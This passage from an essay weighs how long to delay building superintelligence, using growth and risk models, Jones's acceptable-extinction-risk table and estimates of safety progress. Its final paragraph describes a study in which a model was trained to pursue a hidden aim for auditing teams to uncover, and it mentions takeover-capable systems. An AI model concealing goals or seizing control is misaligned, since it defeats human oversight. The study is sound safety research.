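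Häggström's last objection is about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should approve before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't ask for everyone's agreement because that would amount to a ban. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. But a long halt would also gamble with other people's lives, so anyone who accepts Häggström's principle should want to ask people with fatal diseases about a halt too.

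Counting future generations lengthens the best delay from months to decades. Ordinary deaths are terrible for the people who die, but others are born and humanity continues, which extinction would prevent. For someone who cares mainly about the whole future, the danger in each year of waiting is therefore the background risk of extinction or permanent collapse, perhaps 0.1 percent, and the best delay is about 30 years. Bostrom used to emphasise future generations. In a 2003 paper he calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

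Most people probably care about both people now alive and future generations. Suppose Bostrom's death rate holds, background risk is 0.1 percent and safety progress is 10 percent. Someone who gave all future generations together the same weight as everyone now alive would then wait about 6 years, or about 21 years if they gave future generations nine times the weight.

Surveys don't show clearly how much weight people would give future generations. In 2019 the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people to compare peace, a disaster that kills most of humanity and a disaster that kills everyone. Only about a quarter agreed with Parfit that going from the second to the third is worse than going from the first to the second. When told that a surviving humanity would go on to have an extremely good future, about three quarters agreed. So people's concern for future generations seems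 to depend a lot on how good they expect the future to be.

### When standing still is the danger

Under the waiting rule, waiting is dangerous because of existing technologies such as nuclear weapons. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) builds a theory of growth on this idea. If a society stops developing while its technology carries any constant yearly risk of catastrophe, it will eventually suffer one. At 0.1 percent a year, its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 37 percent. The paper also considers a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were set back enough times, one of those standoffs would end in catastrophe.

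Lasting survival then depends on reaching a safer level of technology. As in Aschenbrenner's earlier essay, the yearly risk first rises, then falls as societies grow richer and spend more on safety, so faster growth shortens the dangerous period. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarises this argument and a similar one by Charles Jones, and says that such models seem consistent with the data.

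In one simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present risk at about 0.1 percent a year. The risk peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of surviving for good is about 65 percent. Jumping ahead ten years would raise that chance by 0.7 of a percentage point, and a ten-year standstill would lower it by roughly the same amount. That loss is small compared with the 13.5 points of transition risk that ten or eleven years of fairly fast safety research would remove if that risk began at 20 percent.

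Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion also depends on where the danger comes from. They acknowledge that if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having old ones, complete stagnation is the safest path, and the effect of speeding up or slowing down is ambiguous. Misaligned superintelligence is a danger of developing new technology, because the danger doesn't arise until someone builds one.

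They also assume that all technologies speed up or slow down together, whereas a halt on advanced AI would hold back one technology and leave vaccines and solar panels alone. They write that people worried about survival should support restrictions that are well targeted and do little harm to progress in general. Supporters of a halt can therefore use the theory if advanced AI is one dangerous product, and opponents can use it if advanced AI will be the source of most innovation, as Barnett thinks. In the newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is an argument against ending growth, but a halt on advanced AI would not necessarily end it.

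The philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's earlier model made consumption the source of the risk, when the worst dangers plausibly come from technology. The 2024 model makes technology the source instead. The forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises a different objection that still applies. It argues that getting past the peak in risk quickly is attractive when the peak is low, but if AI makes the peak very high, it would be better to lower it by spending more on safety at the same rate of growth.

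It is also unclear whether rich societies spend enough on safety. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of its income. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is probably a great underestimate, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that reduces risk but has another main purpose. But they assume in their policy results that governments choose the best trade-off between safety and consumption, and they acknowledge that faster growth could increase the total risk if governments choose badly enough.

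### How much extinction risk wealth is worth

A halt would also give up the wealth AI could bring. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, Jones (2023) asks what one-off risk of extinction people should accept in return for that wealth. The answer depends mainly on γ, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to a person. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit, but if γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. Jones uses American estimates that a year of life is worth about six times what an average person spends in a year. On that scale, the average American's wellbeing is already 6 and the ceiling with γ at 2 is 7, so even infinite wealth would make them only a sixth better off.

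Jones compares launching AI with a world in which the economy keeps growing by 2 percent a year and people live 100 years on average. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite wealth at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and lives of 200 years | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

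Jones considers γ values of 2 or more to be more reasonable, and at those values wealth alone justifies very little risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar result with a risk that builds up gradually. When γ is above 1, the acceptable risk is very low however fast AI makes the economy grow. Longer lives can justify more risk because extinction also takes away years of life, and extra years don't lose much value as people get more of them. The case for taking large risks therefore depends mostly on medicine, as it does in Bostrom's model.

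Jones assumes that without AI, the economy would grow forever and society would never break down. Opponents of a halt deny this, but his formula can be adjusted to include their fears. If γ is 2 and AI brings infinite wealth immediately, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 7 percent. It doubles to 14 percent if the economy would stagnate completely without AI. If the economy would keep growing but face a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, which AI would remove, the highest acceptable risk is about 12 percent. On these assumptions, the stagnation Thiel fears would not justify a 20 percent chance of extinction unless it led to something worse.

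Alexander's background risk of 0.69 percent a year raises the limit to 32 percent if every disaster he fears is as bad as extinction. If each is a tenth as bad, the limit is about 10 percent. His estimate of the AI risk, 20 percent, lies between the two, so for him the choice between launching now and never launching depends on how bad a collapse would be.

When people care more about the future, two of Jones's simplifications have opposite effects on the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because an almost endless future is at stake. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. The second result relies on adding up wellbeing across a population that grows because fewer people die, and many people would reject it. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone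 dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. He notes that many people disagree, and that their view would lower the acceptable risk.

Like the 97 percent threshold, these limits compare launching with never launching. Houlden (2024) extends the model so that society can pause and work on safety first. An error in the code caused the analysis to miss some of the best pauses. After a correction in August 2025, the results showed that pausing was in some cases better than launching immediately or never launching.

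### The inputs that matter most

The size of the transition risk has only a moderate effect on how long to wait, though it gets most of the attention. If safety research progresses by 10 percent a year, each doubling of the risk adds about seven years to the best delay. With Alexander's background risk, someone who put the transition risk at 95 percent would wait about 27 years. MIRI wants a halt that might last several generations. The rule gives a delay on that scale only if safety research is also slow. At 2 percent progress a year, the same person would wait about 65 years.

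What people value can matter more than any of these probabilities. For the same AI risk and rate of research, the best delay was about eight months if only the lives of existing people counted (using Bostrom's death rate), and about 30 years if the whole future counted. How bad a collapse would be compared with extinction matters nearly as much. Evidence about whether survivors could rebuild would help with the factual part of that comparison, but no experiment can settle the moral part.

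The rate of safety progress is the most important factual input that researchers could try to measure. With Alexander's other figures unchanged, lowering this rate from 10 percent a year to 2 percent reduces the delay from 11 years to zero. The halt itself may also affect the rate. It could slow the safety research it is supposed to make time for if researchers learn mostly from new models, but it would slow that research very little if they have a backlog of ideas to test on existing ones.

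Nobody has measured this rate, but a 2025 exercise offers a way to begin. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded. Researchers could repeat the exercise every year with many more models, keeping the models equally capable and the aims equally well hidden, and record how often the teams fail. If the failure rate fell by a tenth each year, that would support a pause of several years or more, but if it hardly changed, that would suggest that time alone does little to improve safety. The test could still miss the failures Yudkowsky fears most, which would appear only in systems strong enough to take over.
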